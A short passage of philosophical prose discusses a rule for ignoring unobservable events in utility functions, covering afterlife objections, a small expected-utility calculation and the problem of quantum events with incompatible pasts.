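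Believers in an afterlife might object that the rule drops what they value most. Yudkowsky's advice is milder than "drop the rest", since he would not change the probability of an additional invisible thing. With ordinary stakes this makes little difference. Something worth 10 units with a probability of one in a million adds only 0.00001 units to expected utility. The disagreement with believers is really about the evidence for an afterlife, and the rule can't settle that.

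The traceless past is the hardest case because the rule assumes that the laws describe one definite history. That assumption is reasonable for rain and massacres, but it fails for the quantum events covered by Hartle's argument about incompatible pasts. For those events, the rule gives no single answer about what happened, so a utility function that depended on one of them would need another way to choose among the descriptions.
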